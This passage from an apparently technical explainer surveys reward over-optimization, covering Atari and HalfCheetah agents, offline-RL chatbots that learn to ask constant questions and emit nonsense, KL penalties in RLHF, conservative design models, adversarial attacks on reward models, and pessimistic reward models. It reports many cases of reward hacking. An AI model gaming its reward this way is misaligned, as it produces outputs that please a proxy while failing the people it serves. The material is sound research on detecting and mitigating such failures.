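New labels don't help when the annotators reward the wrong thing. In Pong and Breakout, the human annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized the agent for dying, which the game does not do, and the agent became passive. These problems occurred even though annotators supplied new labels throughout the runs.

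The frozen-model test also changed two things at once, because the new agent got no fresh labels and had to start as a beginner. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of starting as a beginner in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They trained reward models alongside agents on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, then froze the models and trained new agents on them. They kept the number of comparisons the same but varied how long the first agent practised between rounds of labelling. More practice produced a better first agent but worse new ones. With 8 million steps of practice, nearly all the clips showed good running, while with 1 million they ranged from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that clips of mostly good running give the reward model too little information about how a beginner moves. They did not find the same effect in small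 grid worlds. The HalfCheetah result matches what happened to unprotected offline agents, which could do worse with an expert's records than with random ones.

### Low test error and large regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (ICML 2025) proves that no fixed error threshold on held-out comparisons will catch every bad reward model before a policy is trained on it. A low enough test error does guarantee low regret, where regret is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best policy would. But for any fixed test error, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can reach that error and still produce a policy with large regret. The paper calls this an error–regret mismatch.

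A simple case with a single choice shows how both statements can be true. Let D(x) be the share of behaviour x in the data and e(x) the size of the reward model's error on it. The average error is ε = Σ D(x) e(x), so e(x) cannot exceed ε/D(x). If the rarest behaviour makes up one part in 1,000 of the data and the average test error is 0.00001, the model's error on any behaviour is at most 0.01. A policy that maximizes the model's score then gets a true reward within 0.02 of the best possible.

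If some worthless behaviour makes up only one part in 100,000 of the data, the model can overrate it by a full point and still have a test error of 0.00001. An optimizer can then settle on that behaviour, as with the rare overrated answer in the earlier example. The rarer the rarest behaviour is, the lower the error has to be to rule this out, and in an Atari game, where the agent has millions of steps to search, some behaviours will be missing from the data altogether. The paper also shows that similar problems persist when training penalizes a policy for moving away from a reference, as RLHF does.

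Collecting more of the same data has limits too. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that every learning method has regret of at least order √(Cε) + R_max √(C log|F| / N) for some true reward. Here C is a coverage coefficient, ε is how far the true reward lies from anything the reward model can represent, R_max is the largest possible reward, |F| is the number of reward functions the method considers, and N is the number of labels. Increasing N shrinks only the second term. New labels on the current policy's behaviour can also reduce C, because they bring the data closer to what the policy does.

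### How far fresh labels help

Later experiments repeated the cycle of optimizing and relabelling with other agents. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) started from flawed hand-written rewards. In each round, simulated annotators compared runs by the agent trained on the current reward with runs by a reference policy, and a network learned a correction to the reward from these comparisons. The repaired rewards could reliably train new agents, so training against a frozen reward does not always fail. When training ran longer than it had during the repairs, the rewards still worked on simulated traffic and pandemic-policy tasks, but performance eventually got worse on an insulin-dosing task.

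For language models, developers call this cycle iterated RLHF. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of it on a small language model, using a much larger reward model in place of human judges to supply the gold reward. After the first round, strong optimization drove the gold reward below zero. By the fourth round, the gold reward stayed positive at the same distance from the starting model. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimization remained whatever the settings.

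Pooling the labels from every round worked best, though this also gave the reward model more data. Reward models trained on only the newest labels also avoided the collapse, which is more telling because these models had no more data than the first-round model. Restarting each round from the original language model was the most reliable. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued training the previous round's policy, that policy did not recover from earlier over-optimization, even with an updated reward model.

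Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, had less success repairing a reward model in a single round. They trained a model to write a counsellor's replies, listed the habits it had used to gain reward, and added about 15,000 comparisons against those habits to the original 30,000 or so. The new reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%. A policy trained on it again improved and then declined on an outside benchmark while its reward kept rising, and most of the habits it exploited were new. This is a weaker test than adding fresh human labels would be, because the team built the pairs automatically and used the old reward model to help pick the good replies.

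Correction during training worked better. Every five training steps, a second language model read a sample of recent replies and described any habit that seemed to earn too much reward, and a judge then deducted points for it. These penalties raised the final benchmark score from 3.37 to 3.80 when the original reward model was used.

The choice of outputs to label can matter more than the number of labels. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) had a language model write clinical notes for an automated judge that rewarded completeness. The judge scored notes with invented vital signs too highly, so they revised its instructions using eight labelled notes, with a stronger language model standing in for a physician. When the eight notes came from the starting model, which rarely invented much, further training raised the share of notes with three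 or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%. The share fell to 1.0% when they instead drew the notes from a model already optimized against the faulty judge, giving extra weight to its rarer outputs.

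## A chatbot trained from a fixed batch of conversations

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained chatbots that seem to have had both an unreliable critic, like the offline Hopper agents, and an unreliable reward, like the Atari agents with frozen reward models. The critic seems to have had too little data, and the reward seems to have been a poor measure of good conversation. To stop the critic from overestimating, they penalized the chatbots' KL divergence from a pretrained language model. OpenAI researchers soon used the same penalty in RLHF and cited the paper.

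### Conversations as recorded data

The team built more than 40 chatbots of different designs, trained them on film dialogue or Reddit threads, and let people chat with them on a website for several months. These chats produced 14,232 pairs of a person's message and a bot's reply. The team then trained new bots on these records alone, so that it could test them before releasing them.

Each word is an action, chosen from a vocabulary of 20,000, and the state is the conversation so far. A reply is a sequence of up to 30 actions, and the critic bootstraps from one word to the next, much as the Hopper critic did from one movement to the next. At the end of a reply, the algorithm adds the person's answer to the conversation and bootstraps from the critic's estimate for the first word of the bot's next reply.

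The reward combined seven hand-written measures with roughly equal weights. Five depended on the person's reaction: positive sentiment, a shift towards more positive sentiment, laughter (occurrences of "ha"), words typed and length of the conversation. Another measured how close the bot's reply was in meaning to the person's message. The last rewarded the bot for asking questions, giving a reply 0.5 if it contained a question word such as "where" or "why" and another 0.5 if it contained a question mark.

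With so many words to choose from, even modest errors in the critic matter. Suppose all 20,000 words are equally good in some state, and the critic's errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then about 4.0 too high on average. Jaques and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.5, so half of any error passes back to the previous word. If this happens at every word, the overestimate b settles where b = 0.5 × (b + 4.0), which is again 4.0. With the discount factor of 0.99 from the Hopper example, it would settle near 400. The low discount factor limits how large the overestimates can grow, but the bot still favors the words with the largest upward errors.

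### The dropout lower bound

One of the team's remedies was a cheap form of pessimism. Dropout is a technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network. The team ran the critic five times for each possible next word, with different parts switched off each time, and used the lowest of the five estimates in the target:

Q(s′,a′) = min over i = 1, …, 5 of Q(s′,a′; dᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the random pattern of switched-off parts. If the five estimates differ a lot, the lowest is far below their average, so the method discounts uncertain values. The usual alternative, training two critics and using the lower estimate, requires more compute. Both critics would also have started from the same pretrained language model here, so they would not have been independent.

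The lowest of five normal draws is on average only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so the name "lower bound" is an overstatement. In the example above, even if dropout measured the critic's uncertainty perfectly, the highest estimate would still be almost 3 too high. Dropout may also understate the uncertainty, since all five passes use the same trained weights and can make the same mistake.

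### A penalty for leaving the language model

The main remedy relies on a pretrained language model p, which gives a probability for every possible next word. The bot's policy π maximizes

E_π[r]/c − KL(π‖p)

where r is the reward and c, which the team set to 2, controls the strength of the penalty. Written out for a single word, the bot collects

r(s,a)/c + log p(a|s) − log π(a|s)

The log-prior term, log p(a|s), penalizes unlikely words. Choosing a word with a probability of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10 lowers this term by log 1,000, or about 6.9, so with c = 2 the word needs 13.8 more reward to compensate. The average of the last term, −log π(a|s), is the policy's entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its choices over many words. Without it, the best policy would always pick the highest-scoring word. Jaques and colleagues wanted to prevent this because dialogue models tend to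 repeat a few stock replies.

For a single choice, the best policy π(a) is proportional to p(a) · exp(Q(a)/c), where Q is the estimated value. Suppose c = 2, the language model gives some nonsensical word a probability of one in a million, and the critic overestimates its value by 5. The penalized policy raises the word's probability by a factor of about e^2.5, to roughly 12 in a million. A policy that only maximizes Q could choose it every time.

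The team tested the penalty with ordinary Q-learning and with a variant called Ψ-learning, which also softens the maximum in the target. If G is the value estimate without the log-prior term, Ψ-learning replaces the maximum with

log Σ p(a′|s′) exp(G(s′,a′)), summed over all words a′

Each estimate now counts in proportion to the word's probability under the language model. If the 20,000 words in the earlier example are equally probable and the errors in G have a standard deviation of 1, the result is about 0.5 too high instead of 4.0.

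For comparison, the team adapted batch-constrained Q-learning to choose words by sampling candidates from the pretrained model and picking the one with the highest value.

### Better than the other methods, worse than no training

Jaques and colleagues recruited 90 people online to chat with the bots and rate them. The raters gave 718 ratings on scales from 1 to 7 for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, so a bot's total could range from 5 to 35.

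*Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) reprinted the 2019 paper's ratings and added the missing rating for the pretrained model itself. It also reported a new study with 45,179 exchanges, a simpler pretrained model, revised rewards and 80 raters. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Total rating, 2019 study | Total rating, 2020 study |
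|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no reinforcement learning | 18.59 ± 1.76 | 16.03 ± 1.93 |
| Discrete batch-constrained Q-learning | 10.58 ± 1.55 | 10.17 ± 1.29 |
| Plain batch Q-learning | 11.91 ± 1.58 | 8.70 ± 0.97 |
| Batch Q-learning with dropout bound | 11.07 ± 1.82 | 9.38 ± 1.31 |
| KL penalty, Q-learning | 13.98 ± 1.81 | 12.18 ± 1.59 |
| KL penalty, Ψ-learning | 14.67 ± 1.82 | 11.30 ± 1.63 |
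| KL penalty, Ψ-learning, averaged language models | 14.44 ± 1.96 | not tested |

In both studies, the bots with a KL penalty did significantly better as a group than those without one, although some individual intervals overlap. The dropout bound alone made no clear difference. It lowered the average rating in 2019 and raised it in 2020, both times by less than the uncertainty.

The pretrained model was rated higher than every bot trained with reinforcement learning. In the table's 2019 results, the interval for the highest-rated of these bots ends at 16.49, below the pretrained model's lower bound of 16.83. A bot rewarded only for people's positive sentiment came closer, with 15.40 ± 1.49. Yet the KL-penalty bots did better on the part of the reward that came from people's reactions. In the 2020 study, the Ψ-learning bot's elicited reward was 0.25 standard deviations above average, while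 the pretrained model's was 0.04 below, but raters gave the bot 11.30 and the pretrained model 16.03. The proxy rose while rated quality fell, as in over-optimization, despite the KL penalty.

Jaques and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that their rewards did not cover everything that makes a conversation good. The second is that the bots had become repetitive, perhaps because only a narrow range of replies in the small dataset were rewarded. The second has some support from the 2020 study, in which the diversity rating fell the most and a bot trained only to avoid repeating itself scored 15.48, close to the pretrained model's score.

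### Nonsense and constant questions

The bot trained with plain Q-learning asked a question every turn, filled its replies to the 30-word limit, and produced phrases such as "where did you say to me?". Jaques and colleagues describe both the questions and the long replies as exploiting the reward, but the questions and the nonsensical phrases probably have different causes.

None of the seven measures rewards nonsense. Jaques and colleagues (2020) note that the bot's unrealistic language did not appear in the batch, so the critic had no data with which to correct its estimates for those words. This fits extrapolation error well. The long replies may have the same cause, since no measure directly rewards the length of the bot's own replies, and an inflated estimate of future reward would encourage the bot to keep going. However, the evidence is indirect, because the team tracked how far the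 policies drifted from the language model but did not compare the critic's estimates with the rewards the bots went on to earn. Kumar and colleagues did make that comparison for Hopper.

The chatbot can learn to ask constant questions even with an accurate critic, because any reply with "where" and a question mark earns the full question bonus, whether or not it makes sense. An agent with unlimited practice would learn the same behavior. More data or a more pessimistic critic would not help, because the fault is in the rule that awards the bonus.

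Another experiment, in which the team trained several bots with the KL penalty and a single reward each, helps separate the two failures. The bot rewarded only for asking questions easily exploited its reward, but it also got the highest fluency rating of these bots, 4.31, and a total of 14.71. The plain Q-learning bot's fluency rating was 2.36. The penalty seems to have removed much of the nonsense while leaving the incentive to ask questions. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, because the two bots also had different rewards and the question bot used Ψ-learning and the dropout bound.

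The formula for the best policy explains why the penalty affects the two failures differently. Suppose the language model asks a question in 30% of its replies, a question earns 1 extra unit of reward, and c is 2. The penalized policy multiplies the odds of a question by e^0.5, or about 1.65, so the share rises to 41%. Without the penalty, it would rise to 100%. Questions are common in ordinary conversation, so asking more of them adds little KL divergence. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states that the penalty limits the damage from optimizing a proxy but does not correct the proxy itself.

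The batch-constrained bot could choose only among words that the language model had proposed, yet it had the lowest fluency rating in the 2019 study, 1.87. Jaques and colleagues explain that the bot's critic had drifted away from the language model and so gave unrealistic estimates for ordinary language. They also had to leave out the perturbation step of the original method, which may have affected the result.

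Another possible reason is that the language model had learned from films and Reddit, not from the batch, so a word could be likely under the model but missing from the batch in that context. The KL penalty has the same gap because it keeps the bot close to ordinary English, which can differ from the critic's data. Averaging the language models that had produced the batch should have narrowed this gap, but it made no clear difference to the ratings.

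### From melodies to RLHF

The objective comes from earlier work on music. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016; conference version 2017) trained a network on 30,000 songs, then used reinforcement learning to make its melodies follow hand-written rules of composition. They penalized KL divergence from the original network, in the same form that the dialogue paper later used. The share of notes in excessively repeated passages fell from 63% to almost zero, and listeners preferred the new melodies.

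*Sequence Tutor* had a different purpose, though. It aimed to preserve what the network had learned from real songs, keep its output varied, and avoid relying too heavily on incomplete rules. Its system composed new melodies during training and received a score for each, so it did not face the offline problem of being unable to try some actions. Using a KL penalty to counter overestimated values was not entirely new in 2019 either. *Sequence Tutor* mentions an earlier method, G-learning, that penalized divergence from a uniform policy for that reason. The dialogue paper's contribution was to penalize divergence from a pretrained model when learning from a fixed batch.

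*Sequence Tutor* also gave an early example of a proxy that the penalty could not fix. In a second experiment, the network generated chemical formulas for drug-like molecules. The share of valid formulas rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, but a measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417 because the network tended to produce simple molecules with many carbon atoms. Carbon was already very common in the original network's output, so the penalty did little to discourage it.

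Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the penalty into RLHF and credited both the music and the dialogue work. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on the reward

R(x,y) = r̂(x,y) − β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) )

Multiplying the dialogue objective by c gives the same expression with β = c. Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for the penalty: it adds entropy, it keeps the policy where the reward model is valid, and it is part of the goal in their story-continuation tasks, where people judged only style and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic.

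A model trained without the penalty, using a sentiment classifier as the reward, wrote nearly the same gibberish for every story, and the classifier rated it 99.97% positive. Adding only an entropy bonus did not help, so the penalty's other roles were essential. The output looks much like the dialogue bot's nonsense, but here the learned reward itself was inaccurate on unfamiliar text.

A model can write coherently while optimizing a bad objective. In one case, a bug accidentally reversed the sign of the reward but left the pull towards natural language intact. The model wrote coherent but sexually explicit text, which people had been instructed to rate very low.

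In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used the same formula to train models that summarize Reddit posts, citing the dialogue paper. They repeated two of that paper's reasons for using it, which were to encourage varied output and to prevent outputs that differ too much from those the reward model saw in training.

Later accounts sometimes merge the 2017 work with the dialogue experiments that came two years later. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, for example, describes the 2017 work as being about dialogue agents. The distinction matters because the shared formula alone does not show that offline learning and RLHF have the same problem. The reasons the researchers gave are a stronger link. Jaques and colleagues wanted the bot to choose words likely to be in the critic's data, and Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries like those in the reward model's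 data.

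## Designs optimized against a learned model

The Hopper and dialogue agents had critics that bootstrapped, and the Atari agents made long sequences of decisions. Offline model-based optimization involves neither. Engineers or biologists start with a fixed set of designs and their measured scores, such as DNA sequences and how strongly each binds to a certain protein. They train a network f̂ to predict a design's score, then search for the design x with the highest f̂(x). A design is a single choice, and the network learns only from measurements, never from its own estimates. If the search still ends at designs that the network badly overrates, then an optimizer can exploit a learned score without bootstrapping or sequences of decisions.

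A common search method is gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves the design in the direction that raises the prediction fastest:

x ← x + η ∇f̂(x)

Here η sets the step size. Suppose a design is a single number x, and its true score is x up to x = 1 and 2 − x beyond that. All the measured designs lie between 0 and 1, so the network learns a straight line with slope 1 and continues it past the data. With η = 0.05, 50 steps from the best measured design take the search to x = 3.5. The network predicts a score of 3.5 there, but the true score is −1.5.

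### Conservative objective models

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train the network against its own search. In each round of training, they take designs from the data and run 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current network. They then lower the network's predictions at the points where the search ended, and raise its predictions for the real designs so that it does not come to underrate everything. The loss is

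α ( E_{x~μ}[f̂(x)] − E_{x~D}[f̂(x)] ) + ½ E_{(x,y)~D}[ (f̂(x) − y)² ]

where D is the dataset and μ is the distribution of the search's end points. The loss adapts conservative Q-learning, with end points of the search in place of overrated actions, and α again sets the strength of the pessimism. The final search starts from the best recorded design and also takes 50 steps, so it stays roughly within the region where training has lowered the scores.

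The right α depends on the scale of the scores, so Trabucco and colleagues adjust it automatically during training. They limit how far the average prediction at the end points may exceed the average prediction for real designs. This limit, τ, is 0.5 for continuous designs and 2 for discrete ones. In the example above, the search raises every prediction by 2.5. To meet a limit of 0.5, the network has to flatten its line or bend it downwards beyond the data.

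Trabucco and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the network's average prediction for the designs its search finds is no higher than their average true score. The proof assumes that the true score changes at a limited rate as the design changes, and it uses a simplified mathematical model of how neural networks learn. It applies only to searches about as long as those used in training. Because the bound concerns an average, the network can still overrate individual designs, and choosing the designs with the highest predictions favors the overrated ones. Meeting the limit τ, which is a practical setting, also does not ensure that α is large enough for the proof.

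### Results on robots, DNA and materials

Trabucco and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks from Design-Bench, a public set of design problems. Each method produced 128 designs per task, which the benchmark scored. The table gives the median score on six of the tasks, averaged over eight trials. "Plain gradient ascent" uses a network trained without the conservative term.

| Task | Best recorded design | Plain gradient ascent | Conservative objective model |
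|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (body shape of a walking robot) | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
| D'Kitty (body shape of a four-legged robot) | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
| Hopper (5,126 weights of a control network) | 1.0 | 0.092 | 0.375 |
| Superconductor (material) | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.386 |
| TF Bind 8 (DNA sequence of length 8) | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.497 |
| UTR (genetic sequence of length 50) | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.608 |

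On the three robot tasks, plain gradient ascent turned recorded designs into much worse ones. Trabucco and colleagues also tracked the true score during the search on some tasks. With the plain network, the true score could reach a good level if the search stopped at the right step, but it soon fell as the search continued, which is the pattern of over-optimization. The score stayed high with the conservative network. These results show that a search can exploit a learned model's errors without bootstrapping or a sequence of decisions.

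Optimizing against a learned model doesn't always produce bad designs. On TF Bind 8, plain gradient ascent beat both the conservative model and the best recorded design. DNA has four letters, so there are only 65,536 sequences of length 8. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the dataset that contains 32,898 of them, about half of all possible designs, so a search can't get far from the data.

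Plain gradient ascent also won on Superconductor, but that result is harder to interpret because the benchmark's "true" score comes from another learned model, a random forest. A random forest averages the values of its training examples, so it can't score any design below the lowest value it was trained on, even though a real material could do much worse. The UTR scores also come from a learned model, but the robot and TF Bind 8 scores do not.

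Trabucco and colleagues' headline result uses the best of the 128 designs instead of the median. On this measure, the conservative models averaged 0.985 over the seven tasks, and the next best method averaged 0.852. About half of this lead comes from Hopper, where the conservative models beat the best earlier method by a factor of about 1.3. This measure suits a laboratory that can test all 128 designs, but it can hide how bad most of them are. CMA-ES, an evolutionary search, had no protection against overrated designs. On Ant, its best design scored 1.214 on average, far above the best recorded design, but its median design scored −0.045.

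### Ranking designs and learning search paths

Qian and colleagues compared 25 methods on five Design-Bench tasks, again scoring each method by the best of 128 designs. On the Ant task, plain gradient ascent scored 0.273 and conservative objective models scored 0.916. Their own method links recorded designs into paths of rising score, trains a generative model on these paths, and uses the model to extend them. It had the best average rank, 3.1 out of 25, and beat the best recorded design on all five tasks.

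The method grew out of the question of where a learned score has to be accurate. As with reward models, accuracy on average is not enough for offline search, and Qian and colleagues review proofs of this. One proof uses a family of convex functions with values between 0 and 1. A learner can predict these functions well on average, and anyone with access to the true function can minimize it quickly. But no algorithm that sees only a reasonable number of samples can guarantee finding a point whose value is much less than 1/2 above the minimum, because the samples show most of the function but not the part that determines where the minimum lies.

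Accuracy along the search's own path can be enough. Suppose the true function is convex, its gradient is never larger than G, and the permitted region has diameter D. If the learned gradient is within ζ of the true one at every point the search visits, Qian and colleagues prove that T steps of gradient descent on the learned function end within

(G + ζ)D/√T + ζD

of the true minimum. With G = D = 1, ζ = 0.05 and 10,000 steps, this is about 0.06. More steps shrink the first term, but the second stays at 0.05. Conservative objective models apply a rough version of this idea by correcting the network where its own search ends. However, a fixed dataset can't confirm that the network is accurate along the path, and Qian and colleagues say that the theorem motivates their method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

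A search also doesn't need correct values if the designs are ranked in the right order. In *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) therefore train the network on pairs of designs, mostly one from the top 20% of the data and one from the rest. They penalize the network when it fails to rank the better design clearly higher. This network has no pessimism term, yet ordinary gradient ascent on it scored 0.941 on Ant. The method's average rank of 1.6 was the best among seven recent methods.

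This is a reason not to treat pessimism as the only remedy for design problems, but ranking is less promising for language models. Their reward models already learn from comparisons, and developers still encounter over-optimization. Ranking did not remove extrapolation error in Lyu and colleagues' experiments either. On a test function with two inputs, ranking errors became more common further from the data for all three training methods they tried. They conclude that no offline method can avoid over-optimistic extrapolation when the best designs lie far from the data, but their theorem doesn't prove this because it gives only an upper limit on the error. However, Qian and colleagues review impossibility results that prove offline search must fail on some kinds of problems.

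### Testing the designs that a search picks

Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, study a search that scores N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. They prove that if the network's errors average zero and have typical size σ, the winner's expected overestimate can grow in proportion to σ√(ln N). This is the effect seen earlier in the choice among 1,010 actions.

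One recommendation is to test the designs that the search picks instead of a random sample. Suppose a network badly overrates one candidate in 1,000 and ranks those candidates first. A test of 100 random candidates misses the problem about 90% of the time, but a search through 1,000 random candidates picks an overrated one about 63% of the time. Someone who runs 59 separate searches, measures each winner and finds no failures can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such searches fail.

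Ma and Zhao tried this on the design of neural networks and their training settings, where they knew the true score of every candidate. They fitted 432 predictive models and tested each one's winners over 120 rounds. The test results had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with how well searches using the models performed. For R², the usual measure of predictive accuracy, the correlation was as low as 0.33. The test helps for the same reason that fresh labels helped the Atari agents, but it requires new measurements, so someone with only a fixed dataset can't use it.

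### Training reward models on answers that exploit them

A language model under RLHF is in some ways closer to a design program than to a robot. When it adds a word to an answer, the resulting text is certain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that the uncertainty is therefore in the reward rather than in the result of an action. The idea behind conservative objective models applies directly, so researchers can find answers that the reward model overrates and train it to score them lower.

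Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, find these answers by training a language model to attack a reward model R₁. A second reward model, R₂, helps to identify bad answers. For an answer y to prompt x, the attacking model earns

R₁(x,y) − λR₂(x,y), provided that R₁(x,y) exceeds the average score of the original model's answers

and a much lower reward if R₁ falls short of that average. They tried values of λ from 8 to 12, so a low score from R₂ counts for much more than a high score from R₁. They keep only the answers for which this combined score is unusually high compared with ordinary answers. Each one becomes the rejected answer in a new comparison, with an ordinary answer that R₁ scores above average as the preferred one. This requires no human labels. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch,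 and attack that one in turn.

They first attacked three high-ranking reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the attacking answer above an ordinary one but a judge preferred the ordinary one. With human judges, 100%, 83% and 79% of the attacks succeeded, respectively. The 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion model to text without punctuation. A language model acting as judge confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion model, so an automated judge can miss faults that people notice.

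Bukharin and colleagues then applied the repair to smaller reward models with 8 billion parameters. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Language models trained on the repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained on ordinary ones. However, their peak quality, measured by a larger reward model used as the gold reward, rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that quality started to decline later. The whole process took about three times as much compute as standard RLHF. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so held-out accuracy again barely reflected the improvement.

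The method can't find answers that both reward models overrate, because R₂ then gives no sign of the error. The reward model may therefore still have serious errors even when an attack fails. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final language models worse, possibly because the adversarial answers were too alike.

### Making a reward model pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, use a simpler search. For each prompt, they sample 64 answers from a language model and take the one that the current reward model r scores highest. They then adjust r to minimize

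V_r(best-of-64) − V_r(reference) + β L(r)

Here V_r is the average reward that r assigns to a policy's answers, and L(r) is the usual loss on the recorded human comparisons. The first two terms reduce the advantage of the selected answers over those of the reference policy. The third keeps r consistent with the data, which prevents r from assigning a very low score to every unfamiliar answer. Unlike α in the conservative objective model, a larger β means less pessimism.

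Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-N sampling with the resulting reward model does nearly as well as with any other reward model whose selected answers the data covers well. The shortfall is at most proportional to (C² + 1)/√n, where C is a version of the coverage coefficient and n is the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that the network can represent the true reward. Pessimism gives the same kind of guarantee in offline reinforcement learning.

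They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using one-billion-parameter language models. A larger language model judged how often the summaries were better than ones written by people. The table shows results for full reinforcement learning against each reward model, with and without a penalty on KL divergence from the reference model.

| Reward model | With KL penalty: win rate (KL divergence) | Without KL penalty: win rate (KL divergence) |
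|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without a penalty, the ordinary reward model led to terrible summaries, while the pessimistic one led to good summaries far from the reference. Pessimism can therefore prevent collapse without a KL penalty, and adding the penalty to the pessimistic reward lowered the win rate. But the pessimistic model's 40.8% win rate is barely better than the 40.2% from the ordinary reward model with its usual penalty. The gain was clearer on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where a known classifier defined the true reward. The new method scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for ordinary RLHF with a penalty.

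The theorem doesn't explain why the unpenalized policy did so well. Best-of-64 sampling can make an answer at most 64 times as likely as before, which limits the KL divergence from the sampling model to log 64, or about 4.2. The policy trained on the pessimistic reward reached a KL divergence of 114, well outside the region that the fine-tuning searched. Either the corrections must have carried over to very different summaries, or the training must have happened to avoid the remaining errors. One experiment with small models can't show which of these happened, or whether the result would hold under longer optimization.

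### Feature visualization and searches through a language model

Experiments with image networks suggest that errors far from the data could be much worse than these. In feature visualization, researchers adjust an image's pixels to raise a network's score for some category, such as Dalmatians. The result can get a very high score without being a picture of a dog, though it resembles one more than random noise does. Far more images lie outside the training data than inside it, and a network that fits the data is likely to score some of the outside images higher than any real photograph.

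Some AI safety researchers worry that reward models fail in the same way as the models used to score designs. If a powerful agent searched hard enough for the situation with the highest predicted reward, it might find something strange, and most strange situations would be bad for people. New labels might not help if the agent could plan its way there without first trying anything similar, because people would see the outcome only after it happened. A design program already works like this, since nobody measures its designs until the search is over.

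Gradient ascent on a design is essentially the same procedure as feature visualization. Its results were disastrous on the robot tasks but good on TF Bind 8, so the outcome depends on whether there is a vast unfamiliar region and how bad the results there can be. Language has such a region too, but a language model samples answers rather than adjusting one directly, and at first nearly all of its samples are ordinary text. If each word in a particular string of 20 nonsense words has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the model would produce the string about once in 10^60 attempts, so no feasible amount of sampling would find it.

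Reinforcement learning can move a model far from its starting point in stages. Once a slightly odd answer earns more reward, the model gives it more often and becomes more likely to produce even odder versions. In Xu and colleagues' unpenalized run, the KL divergence reached 192.6, which means that a typical answer had become about e^192.6, or 10^84, times as likely as under the reference model. Starting from a language model therefore did not keep the search near ordinary text. Yet distance alone did not determine quality, because answers from the policy trained on the pessimistic reward had typically become about 10^49 times as likely and were still good.

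The attacks by Bukharin and colleagues show that large reward models give some nonsense high scores and that a language model can learn to produce it. But they used a second reward model to steer the attacking model towards bad answers. When they instead ran ordinary training for three times as long as was best for quality, human judges counted only 18% to 24% of the answers as successful attacks on the three large reward models. In the experiment with a known gold reward, many of the over-trained model's answers were still good, with only minor quirks such as too much formatting.

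Ordinary training seems to reach mild errors before extreme ones, which gives developers a chance to notice the mild ones and add labels. In these experiments, the language models had to produce many answers and receive scores for them before an exploit became common, so developers could have inspected samples along the way. The experiments can't show whether developers would get the same warning with a planning agent.

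## Language models trained against a reward model with a KL penalty

In several of the experiments so far, optimizing against a learned score helped at first and caused harm later. Developers of language models want to know how far they can optimize before the harm begins, and whether the usual KL penalty postpones it. Gao and colleagues first measured this in their 2022 paper on scaling laws. Tracking true quality throughout training would have required a huge number of human judgments, so they used a large reward model in place of people.

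### Measuring over-optimization

This gold reward model had 6 billion parameters. It scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair always counted as the preferred one. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs. They optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold reward. They scaled the gold reward so that the starting model's answers averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

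The gold reward rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the results well:

Best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly they fade. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart. They chose the best-of-N formula using only data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The KL divergence for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 5.9 at N = 1,000 and about 10 at N = 60,000.

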